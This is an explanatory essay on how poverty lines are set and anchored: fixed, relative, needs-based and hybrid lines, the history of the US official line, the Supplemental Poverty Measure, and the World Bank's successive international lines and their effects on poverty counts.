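# Absolute and Relative Poverty Lines as Fixed and Moving Reference Points

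## What a poverty line is and what it can be tied to

A poverty line is the level of income or consumption below which a person counts as poor. Governments use poverty lines to count the poor, target benefits and judge whether policies have worked. International bodies use them to compare countries. Each line is based on a reference point, a standard for judging a person's present income, and its designers have to decide what happens to that standard as a country grows richer or poorer. *Absolute and Relative Poverty Measurement* (Decerf, 2022) reports from earlier comparisons that switching from a line with constant purchasing power to one that follows typical incomes often turns a measured fall in poverty into a rise.

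Anyone who tracks a slowly changing quantity has to choose what to compare it with, as someone setting a poverty line does. To find out whether people are losing influence over an economy or a state that AI systems largely run, an observer would have to compare their present influence with some past level, with whatever has become normal, or with what people need.

### A distribution and a line

A poverty count combines a distribution, an estimate of how many people live at each level of income, with a line below which people are counted as poor. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025), an explainer on global poverty figures, treats the two separately because a change in either changes the count.

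The choice of poverty line can greatly change the measured poverty rate, as it does in India. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) puts 2.3 percent of Indians in extreme poverty at the Bank's old line of $2.15 a day, based on survey data for 2022–23. At the new line of $3, the share is 5.3 percent, according to The Week's *Extreme poverty in India down to 5.3 pc in 2022-23* (2025). After adjusting for Indian inflation, the new line was only 15 percent higher than the old one, but the share of poor people more than doubled because so many Indians were living on slightly more than the old line.

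New data can change the estimated number of poor people even when the poverty line stays the same. In September 2026 the World Bank (2026) lowered its estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2024 from 846.8 million to 824.3 million, mainly because a new survey in South Asia replaced an extrapolation. The line remained at $3 a day. Both figures are for the same year, so the difference of 22.5 million does not mean that people left poverty.

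### What goes into the distribution

The distribution comes from household surveys. Before ranking people, statisticians have to decide, among other things, whether to measure income or consumption. The two can differ considerably. A family of six that spends $675 a month typically has an income of about $810, according to the World Bank's *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* (2026). A retired person living on savings may have no income and still live comfortably. Our World in Data notes that most rich countries survey income after tax and most poorer ones survey consumption, so global figures mix the two.

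Households also differ in size, and four people who share a home and a kitchen need less than four times what one person needs. Equivalised household income corrects for this by dividing a household's income by its size in "adult equivalents". Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, counts 1.0 for the first adult, 0.5 for each further person aged 14 or over and 0.3 for each younger child. A couple with one small child and €50,000 a year therefore has an equivalised income of €50,000 ÷ 1.8, or about €27,800. Ireland's Central Statistics Office, in *At Risk of Poverty Explained*, uses weights of 1, 0.66 and 0.33, which would give the same family about €25,100. Neither set of weights is wrong, and both calculations assign the result to every member of the household, which assumes that the family shares its income equally. Decerf notes a growing literature on whether families do.

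A sum in real terms is adjusted for price changes so that it buys the same goods in every year. Going by the World Bank's figure for a family of six, $3 a day in 2021 prices is about $3.70 in 2026 prices. Purchasing power parity, or PPP, is a conversion rate that makes the corresponding adjustment between countries, so that a sum buys the same amount in each. Data for India's *The World Bank's estimates of poverty in India* gives the 2021 rate for India as 20.09 rupees to the "international dollar", so a line of $3 a day is roughly 60 rupees a day in India.

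### How many are poor, and how poor

If five people live on 2, 4, 10, 20 and 60 dollars a day, their median income, the income of the person in the middle, is 10 dollars. Their mean income is 19.20 dollars, because the richest person's income raises it.

If the line is set at 3 dollars, one of the five people falls below it, so the headcount rate, the share of the population below the line, is 20 percent. The headcount is easy to grasp but rather crude, because it would stay at 20 percent if the poor person's income fell from 2 dollars to 50 cents. The poverty gap also reflects how far people fall below the line. It is the average shortfall as a percentage of the line, and the World Bank's *Poverty gap at $4.20 a day (2021 PPP) (%)* specifies that people who are not poor count as having a shortfall of zero. Here the poor person is 1 dollar short, a third of the line. Averaged over five people,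 that gives a poverty gap of 6.7 percent.

Both measures belong to one family, which the economists Foster, Greer and Thorbecke proposed in 1984. For a population of n people and a line z, the index adds up a term for each poor person with income y:

P = (1/n) × Σ (1 − y/z)^α

With α = 0, every poor person adds 1 and the formula gives the headcount rate. With α = 1, it gives the poverty gap. Higher values of α put more weight on the poorest. Haughton and Khandker (2009), in *Poverty Lines*, show why this is useful by comparing a country whose four inhabitants spend 99, 101, 150 and 150 with one whose inhabitants spend 79, 121, 150 and 150. At a line of 125, both have a headcount rate of 50 percent and a poverty gap of 10 percent, though most people would say that poverty is worse in the second country. With α = 2, the formula gives 0.020 for the first country and 0.034 for the second.

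None of this arithmetic helps to choose z.

### Four things to tie a line to

Ravallion (1998), in *Poverty Lines in Theory and Practice*, defines a poverty line as the money that a particular person, living in a particular place and year, would have to spend to reach a chosen standard of welfare. In symbols,

z = e(p, x, u_z)

where p stands for prices, x for the make-up of the household, u_z for the level of welfare that a person needs in order not to be poor, and e for the least amount of money that will secure it. Economists have methods for dealing with prices and household size. The formula is silent on u_z, and Ravallion calls the choice of that level the "referencing problem".

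Haughton and Khandker acknowledge that the choice of a poverty line is arbitrary. Well-being is a continuum, and they find no compelling reason to think that a household's life changes abruptly as it crosses a line. They recommend drawing more than one. The World Bank now has three, at $3.00, $4.20 and $8.30 a day. According to its *Measuring Poverty*, about a tenth of the world's people live below the lowest line, almost a fifth below the middle one and nearly half below the highest.

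Wherever designers start, they must also tie the line to something that settles its later course. There are four main candidates.

- **Past purchasing power.** Designers pick an amount in some year and afterwards adjust it only for prices. This is a fixed line.
- **Current typical income.** The line is a constant share, usually between 40 and 60 percent, of this year's median or mean income. This is a relative line. The European Union's version stands at 60 percent of the national median and, as Eurostat's *At-risk-of-poverty rate* puts it, captures low income in comparison with other residents, which need not mean a low standard of living.
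- **A list of needs.** Designers write down the goods and services that they judge necessary, price them and add up the bill. This is a basic-needs budget.
- **A mixture.** A hybrid line has one part that stays fixed and one that rises with typical income.

*On the Relevance of Relative Poverty for Developing Countries*, an OECD working paper, reports that most developing countries set their poverty lines at the cost of a basket of goods, while most rich countries set theirs at a share of average or median living standards. The authors regret this split because it makes it harder for the two groups to learn from each other's social policies.

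British researchers once used a fifth anchor, the Supplementary Benefit scale, which was the income the state undertook to guarantee. Between 1948 and 1975 that scale doubled in real terms. One study that used it found 59 percent more poor people in the mid-1970s than in the early 1960s, partly because the line had risen and partly because there were more pensioners. A poverty line should not depend on the policy it is used to judge. In *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983), the economist Amartya Sen objected that, under this method, raising benefits would add to the number of people counted as poor, while cutting them would appear to reduce poverty.

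### The income elasticity of the line

These designs can be compared by their income elasticity, which is the percentage by which the poverty line rises when typical income rises by 1 percent.

A fixed line has an elasticity of 0, while a relative line, such as 60 percent of the median, has an elasticity of 1 because it doubles when the median doubles. Hybrid lines lie in between, and their elasticity can vary with the median. Suppose the line is 1 dollar plus half the median. In a country with a median of 2 dollars, the line is also 2 dollars, half of which moves with income, so the elasticity is 0.5. In a country with a median of 20 dollars, the line is 11 dollars, of which 10 move with income, so the elasticity is 0.91.

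The income elasticity of a basic-needs budget depends on how its designers revise it. The elasticity is 0 if they only update the prices, and above 0 if they also add items as the country grows richer. How far above 0 has to be worked out from the record of revisions.

The elasticity determines how much economic growth can change measured poverty. If all incomes rise in the same proportion, the number of people counted as poor falls under a fixed line, as long as some of them cross it, but stays the same under a relative line. Ravallion complains that economists have spent far more effort on choosing the formula for the index than on choosing the line, although the line can matter just as much for policy.

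What elasticity do governments choose in practice? Haughton and Khandker report an estimate that Ravallion, Datt and van de Walle made in 1991 from the official lines of 36 countries. With Z for the line and C for consumption per person, they fitted the curve

ln Z = 6.704 − 1.773 ln C + 0.228 (ln C)²

The curve's slope, −1.773 + 0.456 ln C, is the elasticity of the poverty line with respect to consumption (C). It rises with consumption, from close to 0 in the poorest countries to 0.71 at the average level of consumption and almost 1 in the richest countries. Poverty lines therefore differed little among poor countries but were roughly proportional to income among rich ones. Because this compares countries at one time, it does not prove that any single country will move its line along the curve as it grows.

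Small differences in elasticity add up over decades. According to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* (2026), global consumption has risen 70 percent since 1990. In a country with that much growth, a line with an elasticity of 0 would still be at its 1990 level, one with an elasticity of 1 would be 70 percent higher, and one with a constant elasticity of 0.71 would be about 46 percent higher. James Foster proposed a hybrid line with a constant elasticity in 1998. Decerf recounts that Foster hoped people would stop arguing over whether the line should be absolute or relative and start asking how relative it should be.

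### Two meanings of "absolute"

That argument has lasted partly because "absolute" has two meanings. It can describe a line that keeps the same purchasing power from year to year, or one based on what people need, regardless of what others have. The official United States line adds to the confusion because it fits both meanings. It was set in the 1960s at three times the cost of an adequate diet and has been adjusted for prices ever since.

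Sen distinguished the two meanings in reply to sociologists such as Peter Townsend, who had argued that poverty must be relative because necessities change as a society changes. That conclusion does not follow, Sen wrote, because "absoluteness of needs is not the same thing as their fixity over time". A need can be absolute and still cost more to meet in one decade than in another, sometimes because other people have become better off. Sen's example is an uncrowded beach, which a person can enjoy only by knowing about it when others do not. The person wants the beach, and being better informed than others is only the means of getting it.

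It is clearer to call a poverty line "fixed" when its real value does not change and "needs-based" when it comes from a list of needs, because a line can have one property without the other. If statisticians set a line at 60 percent of the median income of 2005 and then adjust it only for prices, they have an anchored line, which is fixed but not needs-based. A line based on a list of necessities that they rewrite every ten years is needs-based, but its real value does not stay constant.

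### Five people in a boom and a slump

The incomes of the five people in the earlier example could change in two ways. In case A, a boom doubles every income. In case B, a slump halves the three highest incomes and leaves the two lowest unchanged. All amounts are dollars a day in real terms.

| | Start | Case A: boom | Case B: slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
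| Person 3 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Person 4 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Person 5 | 60 | 120 | 30 |
| Median | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Number below a fixed line of 3 dollars | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a fixed line of 3 dollars, no one is poor after the boom. Person 1 now has 4 dollars and can buy twice as much as before, which is a real gain even though person 5 still has thirty times as much as person 1.

After the slump, Person 1 is still the only one who is poor and is still one dollar short of the line, so neither the headcount nor the poverty gap changes. Persons 3, 4 and 5 have lost half their incomes, which cuts the group's total from 96 dollars a day to 51. But all three remain above the 3-dollar line, and income changes above the line don't affect either measure.

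## Holding a line fixed in real terms: the United States since the 1960s

The 3-dollar line in that example was enough to buy the same goods before and after the boom. The official US poverty line works in nearly the same way. Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, developed it in 1963 and 1964, and since 1969 the government has adjusted it almost only for changes in prices.

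### Three times the cost of a food plan

According to Fisher's *The Development and History of the Poverty Thresholds*, Orshansky's original purpose was to compare how likely different kinds of families with children were to have low incomes, not to define poverty for the nation. She needed an estimate of a minimum budget, and food was the only major item with an accepted standard of need. The Department of Agriculture published four food plans, which listed nutritious diets at different costs. Orshansky worked out poverty lines from the two cheapest, and in 1965 the government adopted the lower set, based on the "economy" plan, which the department had meant for temporary or emergency use. Only about half of the families who spent that little on food got a fair or better diet, and one in ten got a good one.

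Orshansky then had to get from a food budget to a total budget. A 1955 survey had found that families of three or more spent about a third of their after-tax income on food, including meals out. This was the average across all incomes, though people often take it for the share that poor families spent. Orshansky imagined an average family that had to cut back, and assumed that it would cut food and everything else in the same proportion, so food would remain a third of its spending. She also assumed that when its food spending fell to the cost of the economy plan, the rest of its spending would be just adequate. She set the poverty line at the family's total spending at that point, which was three times the cost of the plan.

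Marketplace's *How we measure the poverty line(s)* (2014) puts the cost of the food plan in 1963 at $1,033 a year, which gives a poverty line of three times that amount, or $3,099. Fisher's figure for that year is $3,128, an average across all types of nonfarm families of four. Couples had a multiplier of 3.7 because they spent a smaller share of their income on food, and farm families had a lower line because they grew much of what they ate.

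Other reasonable choices would have produced different lines. A Bureau of Labor Statistics survey implied a multiplier of just over four, which would have raised the line by a third. The second-cheapest food plan would have put it at $4,005. In *The Poverty Measure*, a 1988 commentary, Orshansky acknowledged that the link to nutrition had given "an arbitrary judgment" a "quasi-scientific rationale". Timing also helped Orshansky's line. When President Johnson announced the War on Poverty in January 1964, White House economists were already using a line of $3,000, which they had chosen after considering the minimum wage, tax thresholds and welfare payments. Orshansky's first published figure, $3,165, happened to be close.

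### How the line came to be fixed

Orshansky's method did not require a fixed line. Officials at the Social Security Administration noted as early as 1965 that standards of subsistence had tended to rise with general incomes, and in 1968 they tried to update the line. They proposed raising it by 8 percent because a revised economy plan cost 8 percent more than the old one. Staff from several agencies also discussed a new multiplier based on a 1965 food survey. Fisher reports that the two changes together would have raised the line by 25 to 30 percent, which implies that the share of income spent on food had fallen from a third to about 28 percent in ten years.

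The agencies' technical staff agreed to the smaller change, but their superiors did not. The Office of Economic Opportunity used the line to decide who qualified for several of its programmes, so a higher line would have affected its budget and rules. In July 1968 the Bureau of the Budget ordered that the line stay unchanged. A committee then decided to keep the 1963 amounts and adjust them by the Consumer Price Index, and in August 1969 the Budget Bureau told all federal agencies to use the resulting line. Five years after the first update failed, another group of officials recommended revising the food plan and the multiplier every ten years and recalculating the previous decade's figures to match, but the government did not adopt this proposal either.

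The federal government has made some minor changes to the line. In 1981, for example, it abolished the lower line for farm families and the separate lines for families headed by women. But for most families, today's line is the 1963 line adjusted for 62 years of inflation.

### Which prices?

The result of adjusting a poverty line for inflation depends on the price index used. Until 1969 the U.S. line followed the cost of the economy food plan, which did not change in two of the four years after 1963 while prices in general rose. By 1967 the line for a family of four had reached $3,335, but it would have been $3,410 if adjusted by the Consumer Price Index.

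The line now follows the version of that index for all urban consumers, the CPI-U. For incomes, however, the Census Bureau uses another index. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty, and Health Insurance Coverage* explains that it converts past incomes into 2025 dollars with the chained CPI, which allows for people switching to goods that have become relatively cheaper and usually rises more slowly. (For years before 2000 it uses a research series that applies newer methods to old prices.)

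The difference is now large. Since 1963 the poverty line has risen 10.4-fold, while prices have risen 8.6-fold on the indexes used to adjust incomes. The price figure comes from the median family income in 1963, which was $6,249 in the dollars of that year (*Median Family Income in the United States*, from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis) and $53,690 in 2025 dollars (FRED's *Real Median Family Income in the United States*). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 Research Supplemental Poverty Measure Thresholds* (2026) gives the latest official line for two adults and two children as $32,649.

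| | 1963 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median family income | $6,249 | $110,500 |
| Official line, family of four | $3,128 | $32,649 |
| Official line as a share of the median | 50% | 30% |
| Line adjusted with the indexes for incomes | $3,128 | about $26,900 |
| That line as a share of the median | 50% | 24% |

(The 1963 line is the average for nonfarm families of four, which is slightly different from the line for two adults and two children.)

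The "fixed" line has risen by about a fifth in real terms when measured with the method the Census Bureau uses to adjust incomes for inflation. The two price indexes' annual growth rates differ by only about 0.3 percentage points, but over six decades this difference has added almost $6,000 to the line.

The official line may still not be too high, because the prices that matter to poor families may rise faster than the average. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' index for food, clothing, shelter, utilities, telephone and internet rose 3.4 percent, while a comparable CPI-U rose 2.7 percent. If that gap lasted for thirty years, a line tied to general prices would be about a fifth below one tied to these basics. Orshansky wrote in 1988 that the price index did not necessarily apply to the poor. A line can be fixed in real terms only relative to some basket of goods, and poor families buy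 a different basket from the average family.

### What a fixed line is good for

The main advantage of a fixed line is that a change in the count is easy to interpret. The official poverty rate fell from 10.7 percent in 2024 to 10.2 percent in 2025, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Official Poverty Measure and Anchored Supplemental Poverty Measure Show Poverty Rate Declined*. Since the line rose only with prices, a larger share of people must have lived in families with cash incomes above the same real amount. Chatlani reports in *Census data shows US poverty rate drops to lowest on record* that this was the lowest rate since the series began in 1959, when it was 22.4 percent.

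Economic growth can also end poverty under this definition, as the boom did in the five-person example, no matter how unequal the country remains. Some people see that as the purpose of a poverty line and others as a reason to distrust this one, but it gives a government a target it can reach.

Growth has reduced official poverty less than one might expect. The official rate was 11.1 percent in 1973 and, after some large swings, 11.1 percent again in 2023, although real median family income rose by 45 percent over the period. This is partly because incomes near the bottom grew more slowly than those in the middle, and partly because of how the government measures income. The official measure counts cash income before tax, so food assistance and tax credits, which expanded greatly over those decades, cannot lift anyone over the line. Orshansky derived the line from after-tax incomes but compared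 it with before-tax incomes because the only good national survey asked about those. This made little difference in the 1960s because most families near the line owed little or no federal income tax. A fixed line gives a reliable trend only if the income figures continue to capture what families have to live on.

### How a fixed line ages

As the table above shows, the most obvious way a fixed line becomes outdated is by falling behind typical incomes. A family at the poverty line had half the median family income in 1963 but less than a third in 2025. It could buy about as much as before, or somewhat more, but the standard of living most Americans regarded as normal had risen far beyond what it could afford.

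What a family must buy has also changed. "Yesterday's luxuries quickly become tomorrow's necessities", Orshansky wrote in 1988, and there was no timetable or mechanism for updating the index. Telephone and internet service are now on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' list of basic needs. In 1955 paid child care was a minor expense for most families because relatively few mothers of young children had jobs. Economist Writing Every Day's *Median Family Income for Married Couples With Children Is Probably Higher Than* (2026) notes that the median married couple with children already had two earners by the late 1970s. The official line has no separate allowance for any of this. Two-thirds of it is a single amount for everything other than food, based on 1955 spending proportions and adjusted for inflation.

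The line is still a valid measure of whether more or fewer people can afford a 1963 minimum over time. But it has become a worse guide to who is poor today, and the annual price adjustment cannot fix that.

### The $140,000 poverty line

This old complaint reached a large audience in November 2025, when Michael Green, an investment strategist, argued in an online essay that Orshansky's own logic would now put the poverty line for a family of four near $140,000. He reasoned that a multiplier of three no longer made sense because groceries had shrunk to a small part of household spending, while housing, health care and child care had grown. Green also priced a budget for a family in New Jersey and reached a similar total.

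The $140,000 figure can be reconstructed from the official line for 2025. A third of that line, $10,883, is the price-adjusted food budget. Reaching $140,000 requires multiplying this budget by about 13, which assumes that families spend less than 8 percent of their income on food. But Orshansky's third included restaurant meals, which a figure for groceries leaves out. If all food makes up about an eighth of spending, which is closer to the American average, the multiplier is 8 and the line is about $87,000.

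Economists who replied, Tyler Cowen among them, objected that food takes a smaller share of spending mainly because Americans have become richer. Suppose that every family's income doubles and food spending stays the same. The share spent on food halves, the multiplier doubles, and so does the poverty line, although every family is better off. A little algebra makes the point more general. If F is the cost of the minimum food plan, S what the average family spends on food and Y its income, then updating the multiplier every year gives

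line = F × (Y/S) = (F/S) × Y

As long as the food plan keeps the same ratio to average food spending, the line is a constant share of average income. This makes it a relative line, with an elasticity of 1, even though it is calculated from a list of foods.

The formula also shows why $140,000, which is 27 percent above the median family income, is too high. The line can exceed an average family's income only if F is larger than S, which means that the minimum food plan costs more than the average family spends on food. This cannot be right, because Orshansky's procedure starts with an average family that cuts back to the plan. Family size explains some of the problem, since the plan is for four people and many families are smaller. But the line is still too high for families more like Green's. Economist Writing Every Day puts the median income of married couples with children at $143,400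 in 2024, so a line of $140,000 would class nearly half of them as poor.

Green was right that there is no special reason to use a 1955 multiplier in 2025. If the line had kept its 1963 ratio to the median, it would now be about $55,000. If officials had made the larger update they discussed in 1968 and then adjusted only for prices, it would be $41,000 to $42,000. Both figures are well above the official line and far below $140,000.

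### A second measure beside the first

The government responded to the ageing of the official line by keeping it and adding a second measure. In 1992, at the request of Congress, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences began studying how to measure poverty. Its 1995 report recommended a new approach, and since 2011 the Census Bureau has published a Supplemental Poverty Measure based largely on that approach.

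The new measure changes both how income is counted and how the line is set. *Poverty in the United States in 2024* (Dalaker, 2026) explains that it takes account of taxes, work expenses and noncash benefits. It also deducts medical costs. The line follows what families spend on food, clothing, shelter, utilities, telephone and internet. The Bureau of Labor Statistics takes 83 percent of what families near the middle of the distribution spend on these basics, adds about a fifth for other needs, and adjusts the result for local housing costs. It uses five years of spending data, ending a year before the year in question, and updates them with its price index for the same goods.

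The Supplemental line therefore rises when typical families spend more on basics, even if prices stay the same. For two adults and two children in 2025, it was $41,701 for renters, $41,323 for owners with a mortgage and $34,326 for owners without one. These figures were 4.4 to 6.3 percent higher than a year earlier, while the official line rose by 2.6 percent.

In 2025 the official rate fell to its record low, while the Supplemental rate was 13.1 percent, statistically unchanged from 13.0 percent in 2024. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities attributes this mainly to the rise in the Supplemental line. Growth in spending before 2025, possibly a surge during the pandemic, added half a percentage point to the rate, which falls to 12.6 percent in a version of the measure that excludes this growth. A line that moves with typical spending can therefore hide an improvement in the year it happens,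 because the line is still adjusting to spending growth from earlier years.

The Supplemental thresholds are also easier to get wrong. In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reissued six years of them after finding coding errors, according to a note on the U.S. Census Bureau's *Poverty in the United States*.

Bijou and Shrider (2026) note in *Poverty in the United States* that the government uses the official measure to help determine eligibility for several programmes. Those programmes use the poverty guidelines, a simplified version of the official line. The law requires the government to update the guidelines by the CPI-U (Federal Register, 2026). Any change to the official line would still alter who qualifies for help, as it would have in 1968.

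## How the World Bank sets its line and what each revision did

The official US line has kept roughly the same real value since the 1960s because officials declined to rebuild it. The World Bank also presents its international poverty line as a measure of absolute poverty, but it has replaced that line five times since 1990. The line is fixed within any one data release, where the Bank applies it to every country and every year back to 1990. When new international price data come out, the Bank recalculates the line, and its value can change by more than inflation.

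### From national lines to an international one

The procedure starts with the poverty lines that governments set for their own countries. These are in local currencies, and a country often has several, for different regions and household sizes, so the Bank cannot simply convert them at an exchange rate. It works backwards from the official poverty rate instead. It takes the country's household survey, expresses each person's consumption in international dollars, and finds the amount below which the official share of the population falls. If F(z) is the share of people who consume less than z dollars a day and h is the official poverty rate, the comparable line is the z that solves

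F(z) = h

Our World in Data gives the example of Ethiopia, where the government counted 23.5 percent of people as poor in 2015. In the Bank's data for that year, the same share consumed $2.59 a day or less in 2021 prices, so Ethiopia's comparable line is $2.59.

By 2025 the World Bank had compiled 1,747 national poverty lines from 163 countries. For each country it uses the line set closest to the year of the price data, now 2021. It then keeps only the countries that were low-income when they set that line, because the international line is meant to reflect what poverty means in the poorest countries. Richer countries set much higher lines, such as Germany's at $39.23. That left 23 countries, with lines from about $1.50 to $5. The median was Burkina Faso's, at $3.04, which the Bank rounded to $3.00.

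Finally, the Bank counts the people below $3.00 in every country. Countries run their surveys in different years, so the Bank uses growth rates from each country's national accounts to adjust the figures to a common year, assuming that everyone's income within a country grew at the same rate.

Because the World Bank works backwards from poverty rates to get national lines, a change in how a survey measures consumption can raise the global line. Suppose a better questionnaire finds 20 percent more consumption in every household, and the government raises its own line to match, so the same share of people are poor. The z that solves the equation is then 20 percent higher, although nobody's living standard has changed and the government has not become more generous. If that country is near the middle of the list, the global line rises too.

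The poverty lines of the 23 low-income countries also fall into two clusters, one around $2.00 and the other around $3.40, according to Foster, Jolliffe and colleagues (2025) in *Global Poverty Revisited Using 2021 PPPs and New Data on Consumption*, the World Bank working paper behind the $3 line. They tried several other ways of averaging the lines and got similar results. Still, the median falls between the two clusters, so it can move a long way when a few countries join or leave the list.

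### Six lines since 1990

In 1990 researchers converted the national poverty lines of some very poor countries into 1985 dollars and found that the lines of six, including Bangladesh, Indonesia and Kenya, came to about $31 a month. This became the "dollar a day" line. The procedure described above came much later. *An End to Extreme Poverty?* (Kenny 2024), a paper for the think tank Center for Global Development, traces how the Bank derived each line up to $2.15.

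| Line (dollars a day) | Prices of | Adopted | National lines behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1985 | 1990 | A value that six very poor countries roughly shared |
| 1.08 | 1993 | About 2000 | Median of the ten lowest lines in a sample |
| 1.25 | 2005 | 2008 | Mean for 15 very poor countries |
| 1.90 | 2011 | 2015 | Mean for the same 15, updated for inflation |
| 2.15 | 2017 | 2022 | Median for 28 low-income countries |
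| 3.00 | 2021 | 2025 | Median for 23 low-income countries |

Each dollar amount is in the prices of a different year, so Kenny converted the national lines behind three of them into 2017 prices to compare them. The median is $1.53 for the lines from 1990, $1.84 for those from 2008, and $2.15 for those from 2022. The means are higher but also rise, from $1.90 to $1.96 and then to about $2.41. By either measure, the poverty standards of the poorest countries on the list rose in real terms. Depending on which of these six values is used, between 4.3 and 12.5 percent of the world's people were below the line in 2022.

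The 2008 revision had the largest effect, raising the estimate of extreme poverty in 1996 from 1,191 million people to 1,656 million. The title of the paper that announced it said the developing world was poorer than previously thought. But Kenny cites an analysis by the economist Angus Deaton, who found that the new price data alone would have lowered the poverty rate by 4 percentage points, and that the higher national lines then raised it by 12. Most of the increase therefore came from a more generous line.

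The next two revisions were much gentler. In 2015 the Bank kept the same 15 national lines, adjusted each for its own country's inflation and converted the results with the new price data. Its staff wrote that they wanted to change the standard as little as possible. In 2022 the Bank switched to a larger group of countries and from the mean to the median. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2022) explains that limited data had dictated the choice of the original 15. The Bank calculated that the old group would have given a line of $2.08, so the new line of $2.15 was only about 3 percent higher. Kenny suspects that the uproar over the 2008 revision had made the Bank's analysts wary of large changes, and calculates that the increase would have been more than twice as large if they had kept using the mean.

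The revisions also changed where the poor appeared to live. In 2001 the Bank estimated that East Asia had 267 million extremely poor people in 1998. By 2023 its estimate for 1998 had risen to 822 million, while its estimate for South Asia had hardly changed.

### June 2025

The most recent revision raised the line from $2.15 to $3.00, and the estimated number of extremely poor people in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million, according to the World Bank (2025). Prices, surveys and national lines all changed at once, and Our World in Data separates their effects for 2024.

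| Surveys and price data | Line | Extremely poor people in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Old | $2.15 | 692 million |
| New | $2.38 | About 540 million |
| New | $3.00 | 817 million |

The $2.38 in the middle row is the old line raised by 11 percent to match the rise in US prices between 2017 and 2021. With that line, the new data would have lowered the count by about 150 million, mainly because India's new survey recorded more consumption and because living costs in poor countries were lower than earlier price data had suggested. The higher line added about 280 million.

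Changes in prices between countries raised the line by 8 cents, from $2.38 to $2.46. Most of the remaining increase, to $3.00, came from new national lines. Several countries, including Nepal and Zimbabwe, had dropped off the list because they were no longer low-income, but this made little difference because their old lines lay on both sides of the median.

The line rose 26 percent in real terms when measured by US prices, but it rose less for people who live near it. The World Bank reports that the new price data increased measured consumption in low-income countries by 21 percent on average. A person there who had $2.15 a day under the old system has about $2.60 under the new one, so the new $3.00 line is 15 percent above that person's consumption. A line that applies to many countries has no single real value, because relative prices change between countries as well as over time.

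Burkina Faso was almost exactly in the middle of the list both times. Its line was $2.16 when the Bank chose $2.15, and $3.04 when the Bank chose $3.00. The lines of some neighbours rose even more, Mali's from $1.95 to $3.41 and Togo's from $2.17 to $3.51. The Bank says these countries had improved their household surveys, for instance by asking more thoroughly about food eaten away from home. Statisticians set the national lines by adding the cost of a food basket to an allowance for everything else, which they derive from the survey. When a survey records more non-food spending, the allowance rises. The Bank therefore says that the higher line mostly reflects a better estimate of what basic needs cost, not "rising ambitions".

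That explains what happened in Burkina Faso well, where the new line goes with the new survey, but it is a less convincing reason to apply the line elsewhere. In a country that still uses an old questionnaire, the Bank compares a line derived from thorough surveys with consumption figures from a less thorough one. Some people there will count as poor only because no interviewer asked about the meals they bought on the street. The Bank acknowledges that governments design national lines for the particular survey they use.

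The estimate for 2022 fell by 45 million in South Asia and rose by 111 million in sub-Saharan Africa. The Bank also raised its two higher lines, which it derives in the same way from middle-income countries. When it raised one from $3.65 to $4.20, the estimated number of people below it fell by 180 million, mostly because of India's new survey. The combined effect of the new price data and the new line also lowered the estimate. When the Bank raised the other line from $6.85 to $8.30, the estimated number below it rose by 258 million.

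### India in 2011

The World Bank's estimate of poverty in a given year can change a lot from one revision to the next, even though people's lives in that year stay the same. Michail Moatsos, an economist at Maastricht University, points out in The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (2025) that the Bank has put India's 2011 poverty rate at 22.8 percent using 2011 price data, 16.2 percent using 2017 data and 27.1 percent using 2021 data.

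New price data caused little of the fall from 22.8 to 16.2 percent. *India's Poverty Story Transformed* (2025), a government briefing from the Press Information Bureau, gives another figure that shows this.

| Line | How the survey asked about spending | Poverty rate, India, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.90 (2011 prices) | Past 30 days for everything | 22.8% |
| $2.15 (2017 prices) | Past 30 days for everything | 22.9% |
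| $2.15 (2017 prices) | Past 7, 30 or 365 days, depending on the item | 16.2% |
| $3.00 (2021 prices) | Past 7, 30 or 365 days, depending on the item | 27.1% |

Moving from 2011 to 2017 prices changed India's poverty rate by a tenth of a percentage point. The rate then fell by almost 7 points because the Bank switched to a different method of surveying spending. The new mixed method covers foods such as milk and eggs over a shorter period, because people forget what they paid three weeks ago, and purchases such as clothes over a longer one, because a month is too short to capture them. Data For India's *Changes in the World Bank's measurement of poverty in India* reports that when Indian statisticians tried both methods on parallel samples in 2011–12, the mixed method recorded 12 percent more spending in rural areas and 10 percent more in towns. Only the increase from 16.2 to 27.1 percent,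 or from about 206 million people to 344 million, reflects a new line and new price data.

Better surveys thus had opposite effects on measured poverty in India and West Africa. In Burkina Faso and its neighbours, they raised the national lines and, with them, the international line. India is not a low-income country and has no recent national line, so its new survey raised measured consumption without affecting the international line. This difference explains part of the shift in measured poverty from South Asia to Africa.

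### Levels and trends

Raising a poverty line from z to z′ adds everyone living on an amount between the two to each year's count. This never lowers the count, and it changes the trend only if the size of the added group varied from year to year.

In June 2025, the World Bank raised its poverty line and added new surveys. Together, these changes raised its estimate of the global poverty rate by 6 percentage points for 1990, mostly because of China, but by only 1.5 points for 2022. As a result, the estimated number of people who left extreme poverty between those years grew from 1.3 billion to 1.5 billion.

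In proportional terms, the trend barely changed. The poverty rate for 1990 is now 43 percent, and the rate for 2022 was 10.5 percent in the June 2025 release, a fall of about three-quarters. Subtracting the two revisions gives 37 and 9 percent, about the same proportional fall. India's trend also changed little. Its poverty rate fell by 86 percent at the old line and 81 percent at the new one between 2011–12 and 2022–23, provided that both years use the new survey method. Data For India warns against comparing an old figure for the first year with a new figure for the second, which would mix the fall in poverty with the change of method. Economists also disagree about how well the Bank has adjusted India's earlier surveys.

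A trend can look very different at a much higher line, though. At $8.30, the number of poor people went from about 3.7 billion in 1990 to 3.8 billion in 2022, while their share of the world's population fell because the population grew.

Revisions affect targets more than trends, because governments usually set targets as levels. The World Bank aims to reduce extreme poverty to 3 percent of the world's population by 2030. When it raised the line by 40 percent, its forecast for that year rose from about 7 percent to 9 percent. It left the target at 3 percent, so the goal became harder to reach, although no one had decided to make it harder.

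### Should the Bank have changed the line?

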